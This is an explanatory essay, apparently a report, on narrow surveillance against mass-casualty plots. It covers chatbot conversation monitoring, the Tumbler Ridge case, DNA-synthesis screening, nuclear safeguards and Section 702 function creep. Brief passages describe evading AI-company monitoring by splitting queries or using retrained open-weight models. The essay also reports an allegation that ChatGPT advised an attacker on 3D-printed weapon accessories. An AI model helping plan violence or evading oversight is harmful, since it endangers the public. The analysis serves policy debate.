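Festic and colleagues review earlier studies that measured real-world behaviour. In one, Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell significantly after the Snowden leaks. Other researchers found a similar fall in sensitive Google searches. The leaks concerned an agency with human analysts as well as computers, so these results can't separate the effects of human and computer surveillance either.

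The most direct comparison of algorithmic and human monitoring comes from studies of work. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four experiments in which people recalled being monitored, generated ideas under monitoring or imagined working in a call centre. Participants generally objected more to monitoring by an algorithm than by a human. They also performed worse under the algorithm in the two experiments that measured performance. They minded less when the researchers presented the monitoring as a way to help them improve rather than to judge them.

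An algorithm that grades someone's ideas is rather different from one that looks for nerve agents and reports nothing else. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that people will relax once they learn that only software is monitoring them. An AI that can hold a conversation might bother them more. *Peeping HALs*, an older article on AI and privacy, draws on research suggesting that people respond to computers and robots much as they do to other people.

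### What AI companies already do

The closest existing system to the sealed reader is the one AI companies use to monitor conversations with their own chatbots. The model usually runs on the company's computers, so the company can read what users write without breaking any encryption.

In 2024, Anthropic described one narrow method, called Clio. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, then checks for any remaining private information. Analysts can then see, for instance, that many people are asking for help with job applications, without reading the applications.

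Clio has helped with safety as well as research. It exposed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although their individual conversations looked harmless. It also found mistakes by Anthropic's other safety software, which had flagged Dungeons & Dragons players for discussing combat. But Clio protects ordinary users by leaving out groups that are too small, so it will normally miss a lone plotter whose questions nobody else asks.

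Other software judges individual conversations. The newer version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block requests for help with dangerous weapons, refuses about 0.05 per cent of real traffic. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would block 50,000 of them, nearly all presumably innocent. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 1,000 reviewers working eight hours a day.

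Such an error rate is acceptable for blocking because a user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the question, but a mistaken report to the police is much more serious. Threats of violence are also harder to recognise than requests for a recipe, because fiction, jokes and ordinary anger use much of the same language.

Companies therefore have people review what the software flags before contacting the police. In August 2025 OpenAI said that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. The team can close accounts, and may tell the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it was not then reporting people who seemed likely to harm only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose personal data if it decides this is necessary to protect someone's health or safety, which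 gives the company wide discretion.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said its automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that the software had flagged the conversations as possible warnings of real-world violence. Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the reviewers did not contact the police because they saw no "credible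 or imminent planning".

The software in this case worked as intended. It picked out a future killer from a vast number of users more than seven months before the attack, and people reviewed what it had found. The failure came at the reporting step, where the company had set a high threshold to protect users who were only fantasising.

This case ended in a massacre, but it isn't enough to show that the bar for reporting was much too high, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Suppose a company closes 20,000 accounts a year for violent talk, and two of the users later attack somebody. If it reported them all, the police would investigate about 10,000 harmless people for each attacker. If two officers spent a day on each report, the work would occupy about 180 officers full time. Many people would think that worthwhile if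 the visits really would prevent a school massacre. Others would be frightened to learn that the police could come to their door because of what they typed to a chatbot one angry evening.

Closing the account may also have achieved little. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report alleging that, in the months before the shooting, ChatGPT advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and engaged in violent fantasies. If some of those conversations took place after June 2025, the ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. Banning a plotter without reporting them can also lead them to be more careful, without alerting anyone who could intervene.

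### What changed after the shooting

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had relaxed its criteria for contacting the police "several months ago" on the advice of experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. According to Q107, the new criteria allow for the possibility that a dangerous user won't discuss the target of an attack. The company said the same account would lead to a police referral today. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer.

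OpenAI also set up a direct channel to the Canadian police. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in a letter to work with all levels of government to prevent another such attack, and that the family of a badly injured girl has sued for negligence.

The main legislative proposal is the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on 10 June, which covers both social media and chatbots. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and require chatbot companies to intervene in crises (DLA Piper, 2026). The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) describes a general duty to act "responsibly" and protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of a Canadian AI safety group, told the agency that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out.

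Some of those details concern how far companies should watch their users. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, the bill would not make companies search proactively for harmful content, although regulations could require them to block uploads of child abuse material. The legal network GALA points out that the new commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police. Clear guidance would be better than leaving each company to choose its own threshold in private.

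*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, objects that the bill would turn chatbot companies into intermediaries between their users and the police. It argues that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue, give companies a strong incentive to protect themselves. This concern is fair even without the bill. Companies are likely to report too many people, because one that fails to report a killer can expect lawsuits and a summons from a minister, while one that reports a harmless fantasist will probably face no consequences.

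The pressure grew in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

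Outsiders have had trouble finding out what happened inside OpenAI. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents related to the shooting. By the end of October the company was contesting the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Without access to such documents, the public can't judge whether the software, the reviewers or the rules were at fault. A government running a system that read everyone's messages would probably be more secretive than OpenAI.

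### Plotters who ask an AI for help

The Tumbler Ridge attack killed far fewer people than a catastrophic plan would, but monitoring chatbots has one advantage that grows as plots become more ambitious. A chemist who works alone has no reason to message anyone about his plan, but if he lacks some of the skills he needs, he may well ask an AI, and his request can reveal what he is trying to make. Investigators then have a trace that wouldn't otherwise exist, and they get it from a service he chose to use, without searching his messages to friends.

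He can leave a much fainter trace by splitting the work into innocent-looking questions and spreading them across several companies, so that none sees the whole. He can also avoid the companies by using an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run it without any company seeing the conversation. A skilled user can also retrain the model to ignore its safety rules.

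Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones, so an unskilled plotter may have to choose between better help from a commercial model and greater secrecy with an open-weight one. As open-weight models improve, plotters give up less help by choosing secrecy. Monitoring these models too would mean inspecting what people run on their own computers, which would bring a government much closer to total observation.

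## Can the materials and tools of an attack be watched in place of people?

A plotter who runs an AI model on his own computer leaves no conversation for a company to read, but he may still have to buy materials or tools. An engineered pathogen usually starts with an order for synthetic DNA, and a nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. If few people have a lawful use for an item, its sellers can check every buyer without anyone reading the public's messages.

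In *Surveil things, not people*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a whole system based on this idea. Much like Bostrom, he feared that technology may reach a point where one person's share of humanity's resources is enough to destroy the world. He suggested dividing technology into heavy and light. People could own heavy technology, but no individual or small group could use it unobserved. Light technology would be roughly what an individual could easily buy when he wrote, with exceptions for things like dangerous biological materials, and nobody would monitor it. He wanted to keep the heavy category as small as possible while making sure that nobody could cause a catastrophe with light technology alone.

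Monitoring materials and tools still means monitoring some people. A camera in a factory films the workers, and a sales record names the customer. But these people know which of their activities are monitored, and the monitoring stops when they go home, whereas Bostrom's freedom tags would keep monitoring them there.

### What makes a good chokepoint

A chokepoint is a material, tool or service that an attack needs and that few suppliers provide. Monitoring one works best when lawful use is rare or easy to verify, because sellers can more easily rule out innocent customers.

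In the earlier worked example, a very good detector flagged about 10,000 innocent people for each of the ten plotters. Suppose all ten need an item that only 5,000 people buy in a year. If the same detector were applied only to those buyers, it would flag all or nearly all of the plotters and about five innocent people. About two in three of the people flagged would then be plotters. As with the contacts of a known suspect, the improvement comes from searching a smaller group.

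Few real goods fit all three conditions.

| What the seller or inspector watches | Does the attack need it? | Who supplies it? | Is lawful use easy to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | Yes, for any nuclear bomb | Governments and a few licensed plants | Usually |
| Chemicals for home-made explosives | Often, but there are substitutes | Thousands of shops and websites | Often not |
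| Synthetic DNA | Almost always for an engineered pathogen, not for a natural one | Hundreds of companies | Usually, through the buyer's institution |
| Large-scale computing | To train a powerful AI model, not to run a small one | A few very large companies and many smaller ones | Partly, since the seller may not see the purpose |

### Nuclear material

Natural uranium contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, and plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Producing bomb material takes large, expensive plants, so governments can keep count of most of it.

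The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the count in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. A plant's operator measures what comes in and what goes out, and periodically takes stock. Inspectors then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kilograms of material, receives 120 and ships 90 should have 530. If it has 529, either one kilogram is missing or a measurement is wrong. Inspectors also take their own samples, and they use seals and cameras to check that nobody has touched the stored material.

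Measurement error is a serious problem at the largest plants. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium might be enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms. Seals, cameras and frequent stocktaking help, but the accounts alone can't prove that nothing has gone missing.

Inspectors also have to know about a site and be able to enter it. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites. After the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, the agency could no longer verify Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

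These inspections are meant to catch governments. Each country is responsible for protecting the material from thieves, and the military stocks of nuclear-armed states are mostly outside the inspection system. From 1993 to the end of 2023, countries reported more than 4,200 incidents in which radioactive material was lost, stolen or otherwise out of proper control. About 350 had a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use, and very few involved material suitable for a bomb.

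No private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and an interest in nuclear weapons, but its attacks used chemicals and germs. The difficulty of getting nuclear material is probably a large part of the reason.

### Chemicals for explosives

Explosives precursors are chemicals that people can turn into a bomb. Because many have ordinary uses in farming, cleaning and industry, they are much harder to police than plutonium. Home-made bombs have rarely killed more than a few hundred people, so this case matters mainly as a test of whether sellers can spot a plotter.

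EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars sellers from supplying the most dangerous precursors to members of the public above set concentrations, although countries may license some purchases. Business customers must prove their identity and state their trade and the intended use, and the seller keeps these details for 18 months. For a longer list of chemicals, shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours of judging them suspicious. One ground for suspicion is that the customer can't explain what the chemical is for.

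In 2011 a supplier in North Carolina became suspicious of an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, and told the FBI. A freight company separately alerted the local police. Agents then carried out court-approved searches and found bomb-making materials and notes on possible targets. Aldawsari was sentenced to life in prison. Investigators read his private writings only after the two companies' reports had given them a reason to suspect him.

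The same year, Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway with a bomb and guns. Months earlier, Norwegian customs had given the security service a list of people who had bought from a Polish chemical dealer, and his name was on it. The purchase was small and legal, and the service didn't follow it up. His larger purchases had an ordinary commercial explanation. When goods have many lawful uses, a report may show little more than that somebody bought them, and the police still have to sort through innocent people.

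### Why DNA orders are more promising

Customers upload a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T to a DNA synthesis company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Scientists use the service for many purposes, including developing vaccines and cancer treatments. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024), researchers first built an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and the price per letter has since fallen more than a thousandfold.

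*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, describes a comparison of synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which somebody might interrupt a biological attack, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets. None of the others looked as promising. Engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic almost always requires synthetic DNA, whereas restricting a particular laboratory animal, for example, would hinder work on only some pathogens. A DNA order also reveals much more than a purchase of lab equipment, because the sequence may show whether the customer wants part of the smallpox virus or a gene for a fluorescent protein. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make well, and only about 200 companies sell it.

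Staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, wrote the article, so they have a stake in the conclusion. Their reasons still seem sound. The main weakness is that these reasons concern future attacks. IFP says there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Aum Shinrikyo and the sender of the anthrax letters both used bacteria that already existed, so checks on DNA orders would have missed them. IFP considers live pathogens a comparably important chokepoint, and monitoring them might involve records like the entry logs at Bruce Ivins's laboratory.

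### How a company checks an order

The company checks the sequence first. Software cuts it into overlapping pieces of a fixed length and looks for each piece on a list of pieces from dangerous organisms and toxins. With pieces of five letters, the sequence GATTACAG gives GATTA, ATTAC, TTACA and TACAG. Real systems use much longer pieces, which are far less likely to match by chance.

Dangerous and harmless organisms share much of their DNA, so a screening list of every sequence found in a pathogen would constantly raise false alarms. SecureDNA, the free system that Baum and colleagues describe, checks each candidate sequence against large public databases and drops those that also occur in harmless genes. It adds predicted variants of some dangerous sequences, so that a small change doesn't necessarily hide them.

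Vaccine researchers often order pathogen genes, so a match doesn't mean that the customer is a criminal. The company therefore also checks the customer's identity, employer and publications, and may ask the institution's biosafety officer whether the work is approved. These checks used to be the expensive part, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut their cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer without loss of accuracy. At $1.18, they cost about 0.6 to 1.7 per cent of the price of a typical gene-length order.

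### How SecureDNA keeps both sides' secrets

A DNA order may contain a trade secret, so customers don't want an outside screening service to read it. The list of hazards is sensitive too, because a plotter with a full copy could learn which sequences experts fear and which the system would miss. To protect both, SecureDNA uses a form of private matching related to the encryption that let police compare lists of phone numbers.

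1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into pieces and disguises each one with a random number.
2. Several independent key servers each hold a share of a secret key. They apply the key to the disguised pieces without being able to read them. A set number of servers, such as three out of five, must take part.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a code for each piece. It can't work out the codes for other sequences without going back to the key servers.
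4. A database holds the codes of the dangerous pieces, made with the same key. It compares the two sets of codes and answers that the order is acceptable, needs attention or should not go ahead.
5. The database also returns a signed, dated record that the check took place, which the company can keep as proof.

| | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | Whether the order matches, and which hazard it matches if that hazard is publicly known | The rest of the list |
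| Key servers | How many pieces the company is checking | The order, the list and the result |
| Database | The order's length, and which codes matched | The order's letters, and the sequences behind its own codes |

The company still sees the order, since it has to make the DNA. The key servers limit the number of requests, because anyone who could make unlimited guesses could gradually reconstruct the list. An attacker who took over enough key servers at the same time would put both secrets at risk, so the servers regularly replace their shares.

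Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have refused 0.41 per cent of the sequences, all of them closely related to listed hazards, and the researchers found no random false alarms. They estimated that the system would refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide, compared with 2,750 daily alarms in the more favourable of Schneier's calculations. They also thought $50,000 of hardware could screen the world's orders for five years.

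Nearly all of those 100 daily refusals would still affect legitimate scientists. SecureDNA therefore lets a biosafety officer issue an electronic permit in advance, which the researcher attaches to the order. The permit covers only approved hazards and is tied to the researcher's identity.

The system is not finished. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found structural weaknesses in how its parts identify one another and protect their answers. Baum and colleagues also expect AI-designed proteins to make this kind of screening gradually less effective, because a new design may be dangerous without resembling anything on a list. IFP reports that AI tools from around 2023 could already produce designs that screening software missed. Developers have since updated the software, and a few harmless proteins redesigned in the same way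 did not reliably keep working.

Even so, this is the closest working equivalent to Garfinkel's bomb-sniffing dog. Software checks every order without the screening service reading any of them, and a person usually gets involved only after a match. The system would also be hard to use against the public. A corrupt operator might learn something about a competitor's research, but couldn't use a list of DNA sequences to identify people who attended a protest.

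### How much of the market screens

Screening coverage looks much higher when measured by share of DNA synthesis than by share of providers. According to Baum and colleagues, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that screens voluntarily, account for an estimated 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers, or about 10 per cent, have publicly identifiable screening.

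Both could be right, because the first measures the share of DNA and the second the share of companies. A few large firms make most of the DNA, and some small ones may screen without announcing it. The share of companies matters more for stopping a plotter, who can order from a small firm as easily as from a large one.

In red-team tests of screening, people pose as customers and try to buy material that a company should refuse. According to IFP, several such tests, most of them unpublished, show that screening across the industry is too weak to stop a determined buyer. Experts disagreed about the methods of one 2025 test.

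IFP also describes a model of how coverage affects risk. A simplified version takes c as the share of companies that screen, e as the share of dangerous orders that screening catches, and r as the chance that a caught buyer is stopped for good, usually by the police. If he picks companies at random and keeps trying until he succeeds or someone stops him, his chance of success is

(1 − c × e) / (1 − c × e × (1 − r))

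Suppose that screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders and that half of the buyers it catches are stopped. The plotter then succeeds about 90 per cent of the time if 20 per cent of companies screen, 71 per cent if 50 per cent do, and 44 per cent if 80 per cent do. Each additional company helps more than the last, which fits IFP's finding that patchy screening achieves almost nothing. But if companies refuse orders without reporting anyone, no buyer is stopped and the plotter eventually always succeeds.

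IFP wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) repeated that goal in November. The simplified model suggests that reaching it would be well worthwhile but far from enough to meet Bostrom's standard. The model may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out people who never try for fear of being caught. On the other hand, it assumes that buyers can't tell which companies screen. IFP wants to preserve that uncertainty and advises against publishing lists of companies that screen.

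Companies that don't screen often operate where no law requires it. Zakaria and colleagues think this is usually because governments have not considered the subject, rather than because they object to screening. This makes the market unfair, since a company that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal funding for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen orders with software that the standards agency NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least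 eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The new US rules on synthetic DNA replace a 2024 framework under which suppliers simply declared that they screened. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy calls the change real progress but doubts whether NIST will get the money to do the work (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

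The largest gap is that privately funded buyers are exempt. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* puts federally funded organisations at roughly three-quarters of American customers, but a lone plotter is much more likely to be in the other quarter. The policy would affect him only if suppliers chose to screen every customer, and according to NTI, nothing requires them to. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could form the basis of a law covering the whole market, and major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation of that kind.

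Britain relies on companies to follow voluntary guidance from October 2024 on checking sequences and verifying who their customers are. In August 2026 the government was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026).

The EU has no binding rule in force yet. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. It would cover every business that sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

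National rules can have some effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, which gives foreign companies a reason to meet American standards. IFP spoke to a German company that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. A foreign company that sells only to local customers has no such incentive.

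### Customers of large computing centres

Some people fear that a small group could train an AI model to help with a catastrophic attack. Training the most powerful models takes an enormous number of specialised chips, and most people who want that much computing power have to rent it. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the companies that rent it out should check their largest customers, much as banks do.

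A seller of computing power can tell how much a customer uses without reading the customer's data. A 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of that size would need about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Very few customers use that much, and a seller would almost certainly notice them.

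In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement. There is therefore much less practical experience with these checks than with DNA screening, and no public case in which they exposed a plot.

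Computing also weakens quickly as a chokepoint. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computing needed to train a language model to a given level about every eight months. If that continued for ten years, training that once took the 32,000 chips would take one. The trend may well slow, but a fixed threshold would still catch fewer and fewer models as dangerous as those officials set it to catch. A lower threshold would catch more of them, along with many ordinary businesses. Using a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so someone who downloads an open-weight model may never appear among the large customers.

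### When there is no seller to ask

DNA synthesis could go the same way as computing. Benchtop synthesisers print DNA in the customer's laboratory, so no company receives an order. The machines are still fairly rare, but they are becoming more powerful. The new American policy requires new machines to run only jobs approved by verified software, and IFP argues that cryptography can make such checks possible even on offline machines. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that the many machines already in use remain a risk, because the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back.

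Building the check into the machine is close to what Christiano had in mind. This is much easier while there are few machines and few manufacturers, and becomes very hard once people can build a comparable machine from common parts. The extreme case is Bostrom's imagined bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. Controlling those materials would require monitoring nearly every household, which would bring back total observation.

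An attack made of software alone may require no purchases. In 2016 three young Americans built Mirai, a program that took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras and routers and used them to knock websites offline. Because they stole most of their computing power from these devices, no seller could have identified them by checking its large customers. Mirai killed nobody, and it is unclear whether software alone could kill thousands of people, though an attack on hospitals or power grids might. AI chat services may be among the few suppliers able to notice plans for software attacks.

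### Alarms that come after the attack

Some monitoring systems detect a weapon only after someone has used it. The most promising example is wastewater sequencing. Technicians collect sewage, extract the genetic material and read millions of short fragments of it. Software then looks for known pathogens, or for any unfamiliar sequence that becomes steadily more common. Because each sample mixes waste from thousands of people, the results can show that a virus is spreading in a city without showing who has it.

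The purpose of such a system is to detect an outbreak sooner. If the number of infected people doubles every three days, noticing the virus when one person in 10,000 has had it, instead of one in 1,000, gains about ten days. Officials can use that time to isolate patients, distribute protective equipment and start work on a vaccine. The same equipment detects natural epidemics, so it is useful even if no attack comes. The Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (July 2026) set out the British government's new approach to biosurveillance.

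But an alarm from the sewage means that people are already infected. It provides no information about the months of planning before the release, and it may not lead to the person responsible. Like Sweeney's outbreak detector, it limits the damage from a plan that nobody detected. That could save millions of lives in a slow-moving pandemic, but it wouldn't help the victims of a nuclear explosion or passengers on a train filled with sarin.

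## What would keep a narrow system narrow?

An AI that reads everyone's messages would be much easier to misuse than a system that screens DNA orders. The operator could switch the AI from looking for planned chemical attacks to looking for planned illegal labor strikes by changing a line of its instructions. This spread of a surveillance power from its original purpose to others is called function creep. Courts, audits and cryptography can slow it and sometimes expose it, but none can bind a government that changes the rules.

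### How a power spreads

In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and pocket device that recorded which other users had been nearby. Ministers said the government would use the data only to trace people exposed to Covid. In January 2021 the government disclosed that the police could demand the data under ordinary criminal law, and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police use of the data to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime.

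Nobody had to build anything new to make this change, because the records already existed. It would also have been hard to tell a murder victim's family that detectives must not look at them. Function creep often happens this way, because each new purpose seems nearly as worthy as the last and costs very little to add. Only a very grave threat can justify spending $10 billion on a system to prevent mass killing, but a tax office that later wants to search the same data for fraud has to justify only the cost of the extra search.

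Section 702, the American power to collect foreigners' messages, has also expanded. In 2024 Congress added drug trafficking to the subjects it covers and extended the duty to help with collection to most service providers with access to communications equipment. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center told Congress that this vastly expanded the surveillance's potential reach. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, defends the wider duty as necessary because a court had excluded important new intermediaries.

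According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in February 2025 refused the first application to collect intelligence on drugs. The court wanted the NSA and CIA to adopt a stricter test before using information about Americans. It approved the application in April, after the agencies amended their rules. The judges improved the safeguards, but they could hardly reject the topic once Congress had approved it.

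### What the FBI did with Section 702

The FBI may search the stored messages for an American's name only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Until 2024 it could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes. The FBI ran more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules in 2020 and early 2021, according to the encyclopaedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. Nextgov reports that the FBI has admitted improperly searching for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and people arrested at racial-justice protests in 2020. The FBI also searched for members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center. Justice Department reviewers later found that only eight of the search terms for those donors had enough connection to foreign influence to meet the standard.

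Much of this seems to have been carelessness. FBI software used to include Section 702 data in searches by default, so an agent could break the rules without meaning to. Agents now have to opt in to searching that data.

The number of search terms the FBI used for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. An official leaflet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), reports that 98.9 per cent of the searches reviewers checked followed the rules. If that rate applied to all 7,413, about 80 would have broken them, far fewer than the earlier 278,000.

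The 2024 figure is too low, and the Brennan Center considers the true total probably unknowable. In August of that year, the Justice Department learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool whose searches nobody counted, approved or audited. In the Volokh Conspiracy's milder account, the tool was a dropdown menu for narrowing results to particular people, and officials had not considered this a separate search. That explanation is plausible, but it shows how easily a safeguard can fail when it depends on what counts as a search.

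Political abuse is also hard to detect from totals. According to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record, the FBI ran more than three times as many "sensitive" searches in 2025 as in 2024. These searches target politicians, journalists, religious leaders and political or religious organisations. The public doesn't know who the targets were, and some searches may have been proper, such as one to warn a politician about foreign hackers. But a government that wanted to spy on its opponents would need only a few dozen searches, which would hardly show in a total of 7,413.

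The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board warned in 2026 that, under tighter rules, agents may now hesitate to make legitimate searches and could miss a threat.

### Insiders and intruders

Some misuse comes from individual staff acting on their own rather than from policy. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley that he had confirmed 12 cases since 2003 in which staff deliberately abused the agency's surveillance systems. Several involved partners or former partners. On his first day with access, one man ran searches on six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend. A woman who suspected her husband of an affair looked up a foreign phone number she had found in his phone.

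Twelve cases in a decade is very few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff. But some were discovered only because the employee confessed, so the true number is probably higher. A sealed AI that reports only threats would prevent most abuses of this kind, since no employee could browse what it read.

Hackers are harder to stop. A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build wiretapping into their networks so that they can carry out court orders. In 2024 American officials revealed that a Chinese state-backed group called Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. The hackers stole many call records, intercepted the communications of some political figures and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. Such information could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI has discovered. Officials then advised Americans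 to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

Something similar had happened in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when unknown intruders switched on the wiretapping function in Vodafone's exchanges and listened to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In both countries the law strictly limited who could order a wiretap, but a hacker can break in without a legal order. Good security lowers the risk of a break-in, and storing less data limits what a hacker can take.

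### Courts, inspectors and expiry dates

Judges and inspectors can establish what an agency did if it kept honest records that they can see. The FBI's improper searches came to light this way. Justice Department lawyers checked samples of searches and reported violations to the surveillance court, which described them in opinions that the government later published.

Publication is not guaranteed. On 17 March 2026 the court issued an opinion that describes "serious abuses" of Section 702, according to a letter by Senator Wyden (2026). The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to release it by 15 May, but it was still secret when he wrote in June. Wyden's office said the government was considering an appeal instead of fixing the problems. Wyden strongly opposes warrantless searches, so others might describe the findings less harshly. The public can't judge without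 reading the opinion.

Open courts are slow to reach these questions because people rarely learn that an agency has searched their messages. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a court first required a warrant for such a search in February 2025, in the case of Agron Hasbajrami. Prosecutors had charged him in 2011, and his case is now before an appeals court for the second time.

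The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which found that the bulk phone records had made no concrete difference, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. President Trump removed its Democrats in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The Record reports that the Board can't open or close projects without a quorum, although its staff can continue work that the full Board had already approved.

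The board had been free to criticise the government, but it lost most of its independence within days. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that their dismissals were void (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). But in April 2026 Williams was still the only member, and the case was still before the courts in November, when James warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) that it could affect other agencies too.

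Expiry dates are meant to make lawmakers reconsider a power, and they have led to some reforms. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it banned most FBI searches made only to find evidence of a crime, and required the Justice Department to audit every search for an American within 180 days. A warrant requirement failed in the House by one vote.

Expiry dates are a less reliable way to end surveillance. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court approval lets collection continue until March 2027. An older power to collect business records lapsed in 2020, except for investigations already under way and offences committed before then. Senator Wyden's office said in 2026 that the government had more than quadrupled its warrantless collection under that expired power within a year.

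### Splitting the keys

A system can require several bodies to approve any change to what it searches for. Each body holds part of a cryptographic key, and the system accepts new instructions only if enough of them sign. Unlike a written rule, this can stop an official who ignores the procedure.

Suppose five bodies hold keys and any three can approve a change. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of approving an improper one, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.9 per cent. But if one president appoints all five and they always vote together, the chance rises to 10 per cent. The dismissals at the Oversight Board suggest that this is a serious possibility, so some of the keys should probably go to people the government can't dismiss, such as judges, opposition politicians or institutions abroad.

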